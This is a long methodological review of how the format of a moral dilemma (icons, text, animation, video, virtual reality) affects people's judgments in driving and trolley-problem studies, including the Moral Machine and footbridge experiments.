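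Even that experiment would show only the effect of adding words to a survey's icons, because everyone who read a description had also seen the pictures. Replacing the icons with words could have a different effect.

Awad and colleagues also used the button to check their comparison of countries. When they removed every answer given after the respondent had seen a description, they found essentially the same three clusters. This suggests that differences between the translations didn't create the clusters. The check is weaker evidence about the size of the preferences, because the team had first put each preference on a standard scale that shows only how countries compare. If the icons had shrunk an effect by the same proportion everywhere, the clusters would have been the same.

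### Desktops and phones

The team made a similar comparison between desktops and phones. Some effects differed, but every preference pointed in the same direction on both devices, and the order of the preferences didn't change. Awad and colleagues describe the differences as "not very large", again without giving values. In a survey of this size, sampling error is unlikely to hide a difference that matters, but readers can't tell from "not very large" whether the gap was 1 percentage point or 10.

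Here, too, respondents weren't randomly assigned to phones or desktops. People on phones may have been younger, more distracted or from different countries, and any of these differences could have added to the layout's effect or cancelled it out. Phones also had smaller icons and showed only one outcome at a time, so a researcher who wanted to know which change mattered would have to vary them separately, for example by showing some desktop users one outcome at a time.

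Still, the comparison is slight evidence that misreading did not greatly reduce the published effects. If many people had struggled to recognise the icons, the problem should have been worse on phones, and effects that depend on recognition should have been clearly smaller there. The comparison showed no large differences. However, the icons may have been about equally hard to recognise on both devices, or phone users may have differed in a way that hid the problem.

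Both checks concern versions of the same pictures. Awad and colleagues cited Sütfeld and colleagues' comparison of text with virtual reality as a sign that the Moral Machine's results carry over to other formats, but they added that this needed more research.

### Who took part

The respondents had heard about the website and chosen to visit it. Among those who completed the optional demographic questionnaire, about 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues argue that this group resembles the people most likely to adopt self-driving cars early, but they warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what society wants.

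The Moral Machine team checked how much their unusual sample mattered by reweighting the American respondents to match census data on age, gender, income and education. If a group made up 2% of the respondents but 4% of the population, each member's answers counted twice. The reweighted effects were close to the original ones, except for the preference for pedestrians over passengers. This suggests that imbalances in those four characteristics had little effect on most of the results. But the method assumes that, say, an older woman who visited the site has the same views as an older woman with a similar income and education who didn't, and the team ran the check only for the United States.

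Reweighting can't correct for format, because everyone in the sample saw the pictures. It also can't make the Moral Machine comparable with a text survey of a paid panel, because the Moral Machine attracted people who wanted to play what its creators call a "serious game" and perhaps share their results with friends.

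## Driving dilemmas shown as text, drawings, animation and virtual reality

Unlike the Moral Machine, a few studies have presented the same driving dilemmas in more than one format. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* lists twelve papers on driving, and only one compared virtual scenes with text. In that study, by Sütfeld and colleagues, people's choices hardly changed. Two later studies without headsets found larger effects. When Gros and colleagues replaced drawings with animations, students gave some attributes more weight and others less. When Cecchini and colleagues replaced written stories with videos, the effect of obeying traffic rules reversed.

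### Brief labels and virtual streets

Sütfeld and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants drove towards two obstacles, one in each lane, and chose which to spare. In one format, participants saw a computer-generated street from the driver's seat. In the other, they saw a few words and simple markers on a grey background. Each obstacle was usually a single person, male or female, who was young, adult or elderly. The first experiment also included dogs, goats and boars.

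The first experiment had 85 participants, mostly from the local university, who each completed 20 trials with text and 20 with the virtual street. Forty-three wore a virtual-reality headset and had about four seconds per choice. The other 42 used an ordinary screen, with a still scene and no time limit. Comparing the two groups therefore mixes the effect of the display with the effects of motion and a time limit. But the time limit probably mattered little, because people at the screen gave 72% of their answers to text and 82% of their answers to the street within the headset group's limits.

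Across all conditions in both experiments, people saved children about 90% of the time, female characters about 60% and elderly people about 10%. The format made little difference to these rates.

Sütfeld and colleagues estimated each preference in log-odds to compare the formats more precisely. On this scale, zero means an attribute makes no difference, and each extra point multiplies the odds of being spared by about 2.7. In the first experiment, being young added 9.5 points, being female added 3.0 and being elderly subtracted 7.4. Participants also slightly preferred to stay in their lane, by 1.4 points. Switching from text to the street scene had no conclusive effect on that preference in either experiment.

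Format most clearly affected how much participants valued elderly people. In the second experiment, which had 93 participants, the street format raised that value by 4.6 points (95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, 3.0 to 6.3). The first experiment also estimated an increase, but of only 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 4.0, so the true effect could have been zero.

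A shift of 4.6 points may have changed few decisions, because even a large change in log-odds leaves most choices as they were when nearly everyone already makes the same choice. In the second experiment, being elderly subtracted 6.9 points. If someone's log-odds of being spared rose from −6.9 to −2.3, their chance of being spared would rise from 0.1% to about 9%.

Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the word "elderly" might reduce a person to their age and so make age count for more in text. Alternatively, the virtual characters may not have looked old enough. Some participants said they needed longer to tell elderly people from adults in the virtual street than in text. Misreading the characters' ages seems the better explanation, because the advantage of being young should also have shrunk if the virtual street had made people care less about age in general, but it didn't. Misreading could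 also explain why the effect was clearer in the second experiment, where half the trials allowed less than two seconds to answer. Sütfeld and colleagues don't report a recognition test, which could have shown whether participants misread the characters' ages.

Sütfeld and colleagues also checked whether a statistical model predicted choices better when it included the format, text or street scene. In the first experiment it didn't. The result of the second is unclear because of an apparent error. The model scored 1,141.85 with format and 1,118.3 without it, and lower scores are better, so leaving format out seems to have worked better here too. But they report the difference as −23.6 instead of +23.6 and treat it as slight evidence that format mattered.

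The comparison between the headset and the screen was inconclusive. The headset's estimated effect on the value of young people was 1.0, with an interval from −2.3 to 4.4, and its effect on the value of elderly people was 2.0, with an interval from −0.9 to 5.0. These intervals are wide enough to include both no effect and a substantial one. However, the data make a large effect on the preference for female characters unlikely.

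In a questionnaire after the second experiment, participants said they could put themselves in the situation more easily with the virtual street than with text, with average ratings of 5.1 and 4.2 out of 7. Hours spent playing video games, which might have led people to treat the virtual street as another game, made no difference to their choices, with Bayes factors above 17 in favour of no effect.

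Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that virtual reality and text measure much the same thing. That is reasonable for the dilemmas they used, in which the text consisted only of brief labels. Cecchini and colleagues describe the experiments as comparing "textual vignettes" with video and virtual reality, which suggests longer stories than the participants read. Participants had 4.4 seconds to read two labels and choose, which is too short to read a paragraph about the road, the driver and the likely injuries. The experiments therefore show that labels and virtual streets produce similar choices, but leave open whether full stories would produce similar choices too.

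Every trial asked participants to choose between two individuals, not between one person and several, so the experiments can't show whether virtual reality makes people more likely to give utilitarian verdicts. Most participants also had such strong preferences about age that only a very large effect of format would have changed many of their choices.

### Less than two seconds to answer

The second experiment also varied the time allowed. Everyone wore a headset and completed seven trials in each of four conditions, a slow and a fast version of both the text and the street. The slow versions allowed about four seconds, as before. The fast ones allowed 1.6 seconds for the text and 1.2 seconds for the street.

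In the fast versions, the advantage of being young fell by 3.0 points and the penalty for being elderly by 2.5. The preference for female characters fell by about 1.0, although the evidence for that change was inconclusive. Each drop is a little over a third of the preference's overall size in that experiment (8.1, 6.9 and 2.6). That all three shrank by a similar proportion suggests that people answered less reliably.

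Participants didn't simply run out of time. That would have kept the car in its lane more often, but the data favoured no change in that tendency by a Bayes factor of 5.9. Sütfeld and colleagues can't tell whether people pressed the wrong button, misjudged someone's age or sex, or hadn't finished weighing the options.

Another experiment listed in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* shows how many errors a short time limit can cause. It gave 32 drivers two seconds to react in poor visibility. When they could hit one pedestrian instead of five, only 43% did so. When they could hit no one instead of five, only 62.5% did so. It is hard to think of a moral view that would justify hitting the five in that case, so the other drivers probably made errors. Without this second result, a researcher might have attributed the first to a reluctance to sacrifice one person rather than to poor driving.

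The same review summarises the speed result of Sütfeld and colleagues as "time pressure reduced utilitarianism". This goes beyond what they tested, because the number of lives never varied. Under time pressure, the influence of age and perhaps of sex fell. The result doesn't clearly support or contradict dual-process theory. Hurried people didn't stay in their lane more often, but as Sütfeld and colleagues point out, doing nothing isn't necessarily a deontological choice, and a driver may feel equally responsible whichever way the car goes.

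### Drawings and animations

Gros and colleagues wanted to know which considerations should guide a self-driving car. They asked students to rate the relevance of ten attributes in each scene from 1 to 5, rather than to choose a victim. The attributes included physical harm, vulnerability, damage to the car, social status (a person's perceived social or economic value) and moral responsibility (whether a pedestrian had created the danger).

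One group of 103 students saw black-and-white line drawings. Another group of 101 saw replayable colour animations of each scene from above the car and from behind the pedestrian. Both groups also read a short description, so the study compares two kinds of picture but can't show how either differs from text alone.

Most topics had a critical version, in which someone was likely to be hurt, and a non-critical one. In one critical scene, the brakes of an empty car fail as it approaches two pedestrians on a crossing, one of them a small child. In one non-critical scene, an empty car drives down a narrow street with a pedestrian on each pavement, one of them in a wheelchair, and the dilemma is how much room it should give each of them.

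Seven of the 20 comparisons between the groups were statistically significant:

| Attribute | Type of scene | Drawings | Animations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the car | Non-critical | 3.81 | 3.14 |
| Moral responsibility | Critical | 3.12 | 3.55 |
| Social status | Non-critical | 1.47 | 1.79 |
| Social status | Critical | 1.56 | 1.81 |
| Physical harm | Non-critical | 3.58 | 3.77 |
| Vulnerability | Critical | 3.38 | 3.51 |
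| Vulnerability | Non-critical | 3.19 | 3.31 |

Gros and colleagues report these averages with their significance tests, but their tables give different figures for some attributes. The direction of the gaps is always the same in both sets of figures, but the size can differ. For vulnerability in non-critical scenes, the gap between drawings and animations is 0.12 points in the averages reported with the tests and 0.44 in the tables.

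Gros and colleagues conclude that animations made people more utilitarian. The ratings of physical harm, vulnerability and damage to the car in non-critical scenes fit their prediction that viewers of animations would care more about preventing harm. But ratings of relevance aren't utilitarian verdicts, because someone who refuses to sacrifice one person for five can still think that injuries matter more than damage to a car.

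Social status is harder to explain. Gros and colleagues argue that giving it more weight shows concern for society as a whole. A utilitarian could prefer to save a surgeon because the surgeon will save others. But someone who thinks important people deserve better treatment would also rate status as more relevant, and the ratings don't distinguish between these reasons. Even with animations, the average rating for status stayed below 2 out of 5, so most people considered it nearly irrelevant in both formats.

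The higher rating for moral responsibility fits the conclusion less well. Gros and colleagues themselves classify responsibility under fairness, separately from utility. Giving less protection to a pedestrian who stepped out without looking is a judgment about what that person is owed, and it doesn't reduce the number of people harmed.

Some of the seven differences may also be due to chance, because 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false positive. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025. Only two of the published p-values clearly meet this threshold, those for the lower rating of damage to the car and the higher rating of social status in non-critical scenes. One of these two is the finding that fits "more utilitarian" only on a debatable reading.

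The animations may have changed people's beliefs about the danger rather than their values. Both groups recognised most of the critical scenes as critical, at 83% with drawings and 81% with animations. But only 50% of answers about non-critical scenes were correct with animations, compared with 60% with drawings. Anyone who thinks a pedestrian is about to be hit has good reason to worry less about the car. This could explain why damage to the car mattered less with animations in non-critical scenes but not in critical ones, where its average rating was slightly higher (2.34 against 2.01 with drawings).

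The group that saw animations may also have tended to give higher ratings regardless of format. In the study's tables, 13 of the 20 averages are higher with animations than with drawings, six are lower and one is equal. The groups took part about a year apart, and Gros and colleagues didn't assign people to them at random. Both consisted mainly of university students, but 32 of the 101 people who saw animations had a master's degree, compared with 15 of the 103 who saw drawings. Differences like these could account for shifts of a few tenths of a point.

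Gros and colleagues also argue that animations helped people understand the scenes. At the end, 65 of the 101 people who had watched animations agreed that the list of attributes was complete, compared with 52 of the 103 who had seen drawings (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence of better understanding, because people may also accept a list when they haven't thought of anything to add. Gros and colleagues had expected animations to prompt more new ideas, but eight people in each group proposed a relevant new attribute. People who watched animations judged the scenes relevant to decisions about automated driving more often (75% vs. 62% of the time). That may be a reason to use animations if respondents would otherwise lose interest, but it doesn't show that their ratings are more accurate.

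### Everyday driving in stories and videos

Cecchini and colleagues studied ordinary driving, where the worst outcome is a minor accident. They tested the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, in which people judge a situation by a person's character, what that person does and how things turn out.

In one of the two stories, a parent is driving a child to school when a traffic light turns yellow. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up to beat the red light. Then either the child arrives on time or there is a minor accident and the child misses school. In the other story, a man who is kind or cruel to a stray dog drives a cat to the vet and either obeys or breaks a traffic rule on the way. The drivers are all human, so the results may not carry over to judgments of self-driving cars.

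The participants were ethicists, recruited from a list of nearly 4,000 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. About half read the stories and half watched computer-generated videos based on them. Each person saw one version of each story and rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10. The table shows how much each feature raised or lowered the average rating.

| Change in the story | Text | Video |
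|---|---|---|
| A good driver instead of a bad one | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying the traffic rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| A good outcome instead of an accident | +1.97 | +0.13 |

Format interacted significantly with character, rule-following and outcome (p < 0.001 for each). Character mattered more than three times as much in video as in text. The outcome mattered a good deal in text, but in video a Bayes factor of 6.87 favoured no effect. Readers rated drivers who broke the rule 5.17 on average and drivers who obeyed it 3.79, while viewers rated them 3.28 and 4.94. Yet the overall averages were close, at about 4.5 in text and 4.1 in video.

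Cecchini and colleagues analysed answers from 457 of 796 people, after excluding 208 for incomplete answers, 96 for nearly uniform answers and 35 as suspected bots. They excluded similar shares of the two groups, 41% for video and 44% for text, so the exclusions are unlikely to have created differences as large as these. However, the exclusions make it less clear which ethicists the results represent.

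Cecchini and colleagues attribute the strong effect of character to how the videos begin. Both stories open with a striking scene that establishes what the driver is like, and the bad drivers mistreat a child or a dog. Viewers who had just watched this may have paid little attention to a minor accident at the end. If so, a video of the same drive without the cruelty might produce quite different ratings. A film also has to show how severe the abuse is, which a written story can leave vague.

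They say they have no compelling explanation for why readers preferred drivers who broke the rule. Two suggestions are that rule-breaking stood out less in text and that readers regarded the violations as trivial. Either could shrink the effect to zero but wouldn't make people prefer the rule-breakers. A more promising idea is that readers imagined circumstances that made the violation reasonable, such as an empty road and a child who would otherwise be late. A reader who pictured the drive that way might even think better of a parent who hurried.

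Earlier readers of much the same stories reacted in the opposite way, which is a problem for this idea. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) had 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy rate the written versions on the same scale. Obeying the rule raised the average rating by 2.73 points, the largest effect in the study, while a good outcome raised it by 1.08.

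The effect of obeying the rule therefore differs by 4.1 points between the two groups of readers, compared with about 3 points between the new study's readers and viewers. The viewers and the earlier readers agree on the direction of the effect, and only the new readers differ. Something other than text must have produced the difference between the two groups of readers, and it could also explain some or all of the apparent effect of format.

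Differences between the samples don't obviously explain the reversal. Pflanzer and colleagues recruited through philosophy departments and a philosophers' mailing list, while the later study recruited through a bioethics journal, but nothing suggests that bioethicists are more accepting of running red lights. The story about the cat may have contributed. In the earlier study, the details of that story explained only about 8% of the variation in ratings, compared with 49% for the school run, and Pflanzer and colleagues dropped the cat story from their later tests. Cecchini and colleagues used both stories and report the combined results. If the reversal came mainly from the cat story, it would be weaker evidence about the effect of text.

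An ordinary mistake, such as swapping the labels for obeying and breaking the rule in the text group's data, would also produce a reversal. Nothing in the article suggests that this happened, but Cecchini and colleagues offer to share the raw data, so someone could check.

A replication would also need few participants. Ratings in the study had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the true interaction between format and rule-keeping is as large as 3 points, a study with one rating per person would need about 14 people in each of four groups for 80% power. With 125 people in each group, it would have the same power to detect an interaction of 1 point.

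In a second study, Cecchini and colleagues showed 146 students videos on a 360-degree screen. Each student watched 15 clips from five stories and rated them from their own point of view and from society's. On the personal ratings, a good driver raised the average by 3.27 points, obeying the rule by 0.88 and a good outcome by 0.73, so video doesn't always make people ignore how a drive ends.

Cecchini and colleagues take these results as an encouraging sign that judgments come closer to their model as the setting becomes more realistic. However, the second study had no text group. It also used students instead of ethicists, added three stories and showed each person several versions, and any of these changes could explain why its results differed from the first study's. Moreover, judgments of the written stories in Pflanzer and colleagues' study already fitted the model well.

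### Why the studies might disagree

The small differences found by Sütfeld and colleagues don't strictly contradict the reversal found by Cecchini and colleagues, because the two studies varied different attributes. A word or a glance can convey that someone is young or female, but it takes a story to show that someone is a neglectful parent. A format could therefore change how much weight people give to character without changing how much they give to age.

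The stakes differed too. People who must choose between a child's death and an elderly person's may already have a firm view, so the format is less likely to change their verdict. Few people have firm views on whether a parent may speed up at a yellow light. Cecchini and colleagues call for future research to check whether their results hold when lives are at risk. Stakes may not be the whole explanation, though, because Gros and colleagues found differences between formats in both critical and non-critical scenes. The largest difference, for damage to the car, was in a non-critical scene, and the next largest, for moral responsibility, was in a critical one.

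Another possibility is the length of the text. A label such as "elderly" leaves the reader little to interpret. A story describes more but still leaves gaps, such as how fast the car was going or whether anyone else was near the junction. Readers fill these gaps differently, while a film shows everyone the same scene. If length matters, short labels and full stories should produce different answers even without pictures. The experiment by Kusev and colleagues suggests that they can, because a fuller description of a trolley case greatly changed the answers.

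The task may matter because it affects which cases people can compare. Participants in the experiments by Sütfeld and colleagues saw both potential victims at once, so they could hardly overlook a difference in age. Ethicists in the study by Cecchini and colleagues saw only one version of each story. Someone who read about a driver stopping at a yellow light never saw the same driver speed up, and might not have thought of the stop as a moral choice. A format that draws attention to the stop could therefore make a large difference. This explanation would fit the second study by Cecchini and colleagues, in which students saw several versions and all three features affected their ratings.

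Virtual reality can also look more influential than it is when studies offer different answer options. In *Perceptions of moral dilemmas in a virtual reality car simulation*, a car hit one of two pedestrians depending on their occupation, body size or gender. Most participants said they would prefer a random choice, and the researchers suggest that virtual reality explains why this differed from earlier findings. But at least one earlier study, the Moral Machine, did not offer a random choice, so its respondents, who saw icons, might have preferred one too.

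The videos also contained details that the stories may have lacked, including how the abuse looked and how hard the cars collided. Adding a third group who read a full written account of the video, from the abuse in the opening scene to the damage at the end, would help show whether these details explain the result. Repeating the test with a fatal collision instead of a minor accident would show whether the stakes change the result.

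## Classic trolley cases in text, film and virtual reality

Virtual reality barely changed whom people saved in the driving dilemmas that Sütfeld and colleagues tested, but it seems to matter a great deal in the footbridge case. Most readers say they wouldn't push the man, but in several experiments most people who stood behind him in a virtual scene pushed him. The gap is smaller in the switch case, partly because most readers already favour throwing the switch.

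However, most of these experiments changed the task along with the medium, because only the people in virtual reality had to act.

### The switch case

Navarrete, McDonald and colleagues ran one of the first of these experiments in 2012, and *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* summarises it along with most of the later ones. They put 293 people in a virtual switch case. To save the five, one group had to pull a lever and the other had to leave it alone. In the first group 90.5% saved the five, compared with 88.5% in the second.

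These rates are higher than the 81% that Awad and colleagues found online, but the experiment had no text group, so the sample or the wording could explain the difference. In the second group, where pulling the lever killed five people, only about one in nine pulled it. This helps rule out the possibility that virtual reality simply made people want to use the lever in front of them.

Patil, Cogoni and colleagues compared text with virtual reality in 2014. Forty people judged written dilemmas like the switch case and, in a separate session, faced the same dilemmas in a virtual environment on a desktop screen. According to the review, they chose the utilitarian option in an average of 76% of the written dilemmas and 95% of the virtual ones. The gap was larger among people who read the dilemmas first. Those who started with the virtual versions tended to stick to their choices when they later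 read the text, so the 19-point gap may understate the effect on people who see only one format.

The two versions also measured different things. In the written version, people said whether it was appropriate to turn the trolley, while the virtual version recorded whether people turned it. Someone could think an act inappropriate and still do it, so this experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the medium.

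Niforatos, Vourvopoulos and colleagues (2020) found a much smaller gap. They gave 60 people dilemmas on paper or in virtual reality, including five versions of the trolley case. In the trolley cases, 82% of decisions were utilitarian in virtual reality and 76.7% on paper. They concluded that virtual reality encourages utilitarian decisions and strengthens the tendency to spare the young, but the trolley results alone are weak evidence of any effect. If 30 people in each group judged all five versions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +14 points, even if we treat each person's five answers as independent.

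### The footbridge case

The best-documented comparison is *Virtual Morality* (2016), which reports an experiment run first with 40 psychology students and then with 60 members of the public. Half of each sample read the footbridge case among nine other dilemmas. They had ten seconds to answer each of two questions, first "Is it morally acceptable?" and then "Would you do it?"

The other half wore a headset that placed them on a bridge behind a large man. After 30 seconds, a voice told them a train was coming. After another 25 seconds, the voice told them they could push the man to save the people on the track, and that it was their choice. They then had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing, and stayed in the scene long enough to see the result.

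Among the students, 20% of readers found pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it, while 70% of those in virtual reality pushed. Among the public, the figures were 10%, 10% and 63%. The groups were small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. For both students and the public, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the share who said they would push and the share who did is entirely above 30 percentage points.

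In the second experiment, the virtual-reality group happened to score much higher on a measure of psychopathy, which tends to go with utilitarian verdicts. This difference is unlikely to explain the result, because the student groups had identical average psychopathy scores and showed an even larger gap in verdicts.

Other experiments have found a gap in the same direction:

| Experiment | Case | People | Utilitarian in text | Utilitarian in virtual reality |
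|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | Switch | 40 | 76% | 95% |
| Niforatos and colleagues | Switch | 60 | 77% | 82% |
| *Virtual Morality*, students | Footbridge | 40 | 10% | 70% |
| *Virtual Morality*, public | Footbridge | 60 | 10% | 63% |
| *Simulating Moral Actions* | Footbridge | 40 | 41% | 54% |
| *Alcohol, empathy, and morality* | Footbridge | 48 | 13% | 71% |
| *Physical presence during moral action* | Footbridge | 107 | 31% | 43% |
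| Maćkiewicz and colleagues | Footbridge | 82 | 18% | 53% |

For *Virtual Morality*, the text figures show the share of participants who said they would push. In Francis, Gummerum and colleagues' *Alcohol, empathy, and morality* (2019), the same people did both tasks after drinking alcohol or a placebo. Alcohol made no significant difference, so the table combines the groups.

The gap ranges from 12 to 60 points in the footbridge case, and some of the smaller gaps could be chance. *Physical presence during moral action in immersive virtual reality* (Terbeck, Charlesford and colleagues, 2021) had 107 participants. If its groups were about equal in size, the interval for its 12-point gap runs from about −6 to +30. Terbeck worked on every footbridge experiment in the table except the one by Maćkiewicz, Wodowski and Andrusiewicz (2023). Theirs is therefore an important replication, especially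 since they changed both the virtual scene and the written story and still found a gap of 35 points.

### Judging an act and carrying it out

In *Virtual Morality*, the gap doesn't shrink when readers are asked what they would do instead of what is acceptable. Among the students, it widens from 50 points to 60.

But saying "I would push him" is a prediction, and people may predict their own behaviour badly. The experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the scene from the effect of having to act in it. A researcher could separate the two by stopping the virtual scene just before the decision and asking some people whether they would push, while others go on to act. Acting explains the gap if those who only answer respond like readers, and seeing the scene explains it if they respond like those who act.

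In a pilot study, Pan and Slater (2011) replaced the trolley with a gunman in an art gallery and compared a virtual scene projected around people with the same scene on a desktop screen. In a questionnaire afterwards, people who had been in the immersive version were more likely to give utilitarian answers, so immersion may affect what people say as well as what they do. However, the study had only 36 participants, and they may have wanted to justify what they had just done.

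In the driving experiments by Sütfeld and colleagues, by contrast, participants had to steer a car in both formats, and their choices hardly changed. We would expect this result if having to act accounts for most of the footbridge gap. However, the dilemmas were about age and gender, and nobody had to push anyone.

### More emotion but fewer refusals

Dual-process theory led some researchers to expect more refusals in a more emotional format. *Virtual Morality* found that virtual reality did arouse people more, but far more people pushed than in the text version. Heart rate rose by 5 to 6 beats per minute during the virtual dilemma. Among those who read the dilemma, it fell by 0.5 for students and rose by 1.5 for members of the public. The headset alone wasn't responsible for the increase, because heart rate fell during a virtual task with no moral content.

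Comparisons of people within the same experiment give conflicting results, so they don't resolve the puzzle. Navarrete and colleagues found that people who were more aroused made fewer utilitarian choices, as the theory predicts, while Patil and colleagues found that they made more. *Virtual Morality* found no relationship, but it kept measuring heart rate until after the collision, so the readings partly reflect people's reactions to what they had done. The unexpected pattern also appeared without a headset. *You can't judge me!* measured the electrical response of 62 people's skin as they read dilemmas. Higher arousal went with more utilitarian choices when the harm was direct, as in the footbridge case, and was unrelated to choices when the harm was indirect.

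One reason for the conflict may be that heart rate and skin response measure how strongly people feel but not what they feel strongly about. Someone on the bridge could be horrified at the thought of pushing the man, which favours refusing, or of watching five people die, which favours pushing.

There is some evidence that feelings can lead people to either choice. In *Will I Regret It?*, participants rated their emotions about their choice and those they would have felt about the alternative. They tended to choose the option with the less intense negative emotions. In dilemmas like the switch case, they reported more regret and anger about letting the larger group die than about sacrificing one person. Liu, Dai and Cao (2025) tried to change people's feelings directly. According to the review, people who saw images of others in pain made utilitarian choices 40% of the time, compared with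 20% for those who saw other images.

These results weaken the prediction that a more emotional format will produce more refusals. They count less against dual-process theory itself, which is about people's aversion to a particular act. A scene could leave that aversion unchanged and still lead more people to push if it increased their distress about the five.

### Did seeing the victims make people push?

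*Virtual Morality* explains its results with psychologist Fiery Cushman's theory that people attach value both to actions and to outcomes. Pushing someone feels wrong because it has usually led to bad results in the past, while the death of five people is bad as an outcome. Readers have to imagine those deaths, but people in the virtual scene can see the potential victims. Seeing them gives the outcome more weight and makes people more willing to push.

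The theory doesn't clearly predict this, because the headset also makes the act more vivid. The large man is right in front of the participant and shouts if he falls. Making both sides of the conflict more vivid could shift verdicts in either direction.

The direct tests don't support the explanation either. When Maćkiewicz and colleagues made the consequences of doing nothing easier to see and hear in their second experiment, people's choices didn't change significantly. In the first experiment of *Simulating Moral Actions*, people couldn't see the victims and used a robotic arm that simulated the force of a push, but 54% still chose to sacrifice one person. The gap with text was only 13 points in that experiment, so visibility may have some effect, but 40 people are too few to settle it.

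The shouting of the people on the track doesn't explain much of the pushing. Among the participants who pushed in *Virtual Morality*, only one of the 14 students and about one in six members of the public did so after the shouting began.

### Other explanations for the gap

Another proposal, which the review attributes to *Simulating Moral Actions*, is that people judge from an outsider's perspective, under the influence of cultural norms, but act from their own. The reasons people gave Terbeck and colleagues partly fit this, since readers more often mentioned abstract principles, which resemble norms. But readers also more often mentioned consequences for themselves, such as breaking the law, while people in virtual reality more often mentioned the people involved. If acting made people more concerned about their own interests, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

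However, these reasons don't explain why more people pushed. One example of concern for the people involved was not wanting to hurt a particular person, which is a reason not to push the man. People also gave their reasons after the dilemma, and may not have known what had influenced their choice.

The virtual scene may simply have encouraged people to push. Before the dilemma in *Virtual Morality*, everyone in the virtual-reality group practised pushing an object with the joystick when they heard a tone. Then a voice suggested pushing the man and told them to do it now if they were going to. Readers had no such practice or prompt. Ramirez (2019), whose criticisms the review summarises, objected that the voice gave people the idea of pushing.

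The wording also differed. The written story stated that the man would die and the five would live, whereas the voice in the headset mentioned only saving the people. *Virtual Morality* acknowledges this but argues that the scene made the killing obvious. Still, when Kusev and colleagues reworded a written footbridge case, answers shifted by more than either gap in *Virtual Morality*, so wording alone could in principle account for the whole effect. A fairer comparison would give readers the same words that people hear in the headset.

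*Virtual Morality* tested in a separate experiment whether the joystick itself encouraged pushing. Forty students answered ten written dilemmas, half of them by pushing a joystick forward for "yes" and half with a keyboard. The device made no significant difference. This is mild evidence against an effect of the joystick, but the experiment didn't test the practice task or the voice.

A virtual version of Gawronski and Ng's reversed footbridge case, in which grabbing the falling man means the five die, would be a better test. People should be more likely to let him fall if virtual reality makes them care more about the five, and more likely to grab him if it makes them readier to do whatever the scene prompts. Results from Navarrete and colleagues' second group suggest that a general urge to act isn't strong in the switch case, but their scene may have encouraged action less.

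People may also push because they know that nobody will get hurt. Pressing a joystick is easier than shoving a man, and the scene may feel like a game. Prior gaming experience didn't predict who pushed in either *Virtual Morality* experiment, but with only 20 and 30 people in virtual reality, the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship. In a second experiment in *Simulating Moral Actions*, 25 people could push a sculpture that felt like a body, and 56% did. That is slightly lower than the 63% who pushed with a joystick, although the review describes it as reinforcing the utilitarian trend. The result is better evidence that a more realistic push doesn't stop most people. It doesn't show whether they would push a real man, since that would kill him and could lead to prison.

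### Film and the distance to the victim

Film lets researchers show a detailed scene without asking people to act it out. In *The closer you are, the more it hurts* (Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano, 2026), people watched interactive first-person videos of the footbridge case and chose whether to sacrifice the man. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026), a news report on the work, describes three versions of the scene, which involved pushing the victim, using a gun, or pulling a lever to open a trapdoor. Each of the 261 participants in the first study saw all three (Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano, 2024, *Emotional Dynamics in Moral Decision-Making*).

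People were less willing to sacrifice a victim who seemed closer. But the action changed along with the distance, so an aversion to pushing could also explain the pattern. In the second study, with 46 people, the action was always pulling a lever, and only the visible distance changed. Kara-Yakoubian reports that greater distance still made people more utilitarian. Alfeo and colleagues conclude more cautiously in their abstract that large differences in perceived distance affect choices but minor ones don't.

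The studies had no text group, so they can't show whether film changes verdicts. They do show that a picture has to specify distance, as it does viewpoint, while a story can leave it unstated. Two films of the same dilemma might therefore produce different verdicts, and comparing only one of them with text could be misleading about film's effect.

### Film and the reasons for a verdict

A film could also leave a verdict unchanged but alter the reason for it. McCurrie, Crone and colleagues (2018), in *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, argue that the medium may affect why an act seems wrong as well as how wrong it seems. Faces and voices on film reveal remorse, fear and the relationship between people, while readers have to imagine these details. McCurrie and colleagues cite reviews suggesting that up to 90% of studies of moral judgment have used only text, and they worry that theories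 based on those studies describe reactions to text more than moral judgment in general.

Researchers assembled 69 short YouTube clips of wrongdoing, such as a player hitting his coach. They had 575 people in the United States and Australia rate the candidate clips and pick the main reason each act was wrong, such as cruelty, unfairness or disloyalty. The clips are useful for testing whether format changes people's verdicts, but the ratings don't test this, because nobody read a written version of the same events.

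Part of McCurrie and colleagues' argument also fits poorly with the virtual-reality results. They suggest that text encourages abstract thinking, which goes with more attention to ends than means. That would make readers more willing than viewers to sacrifice one person for five, but in the footbridge experiments readers were less willing.

In *Moral Judgment in Video Games*, a small study from the University of Luxembourg, Grohmann, Holl and Melzer compared film with text. They predicted that people would judge wrongdoing more harshly on video. Online, 276 participants responded to six scenes from the game *Red Dead Redemption 2*, each shown as a clip or a written transcription. They said whether the behaviour was acceptable and whether they would do the same. The table shows the percentage who answered yes.

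| Type of wrongdoing | Acceptable, text | Acceptable, video | Would do it, text | Would do it, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal harm | 9.7 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 18.3 |
| Impersonal harm | 8.1 | 12.0 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Unfairness | 12.5 | 9.3 | 19.2 | 13.2 |
| Disloyalty | 17.4 | 15.3 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Disrespect for authority | 46.7 | 56.4 | 25.5 | 27.8 |
| Impurity | 86.4 | 86.2 | 49.7 | 32.1 |

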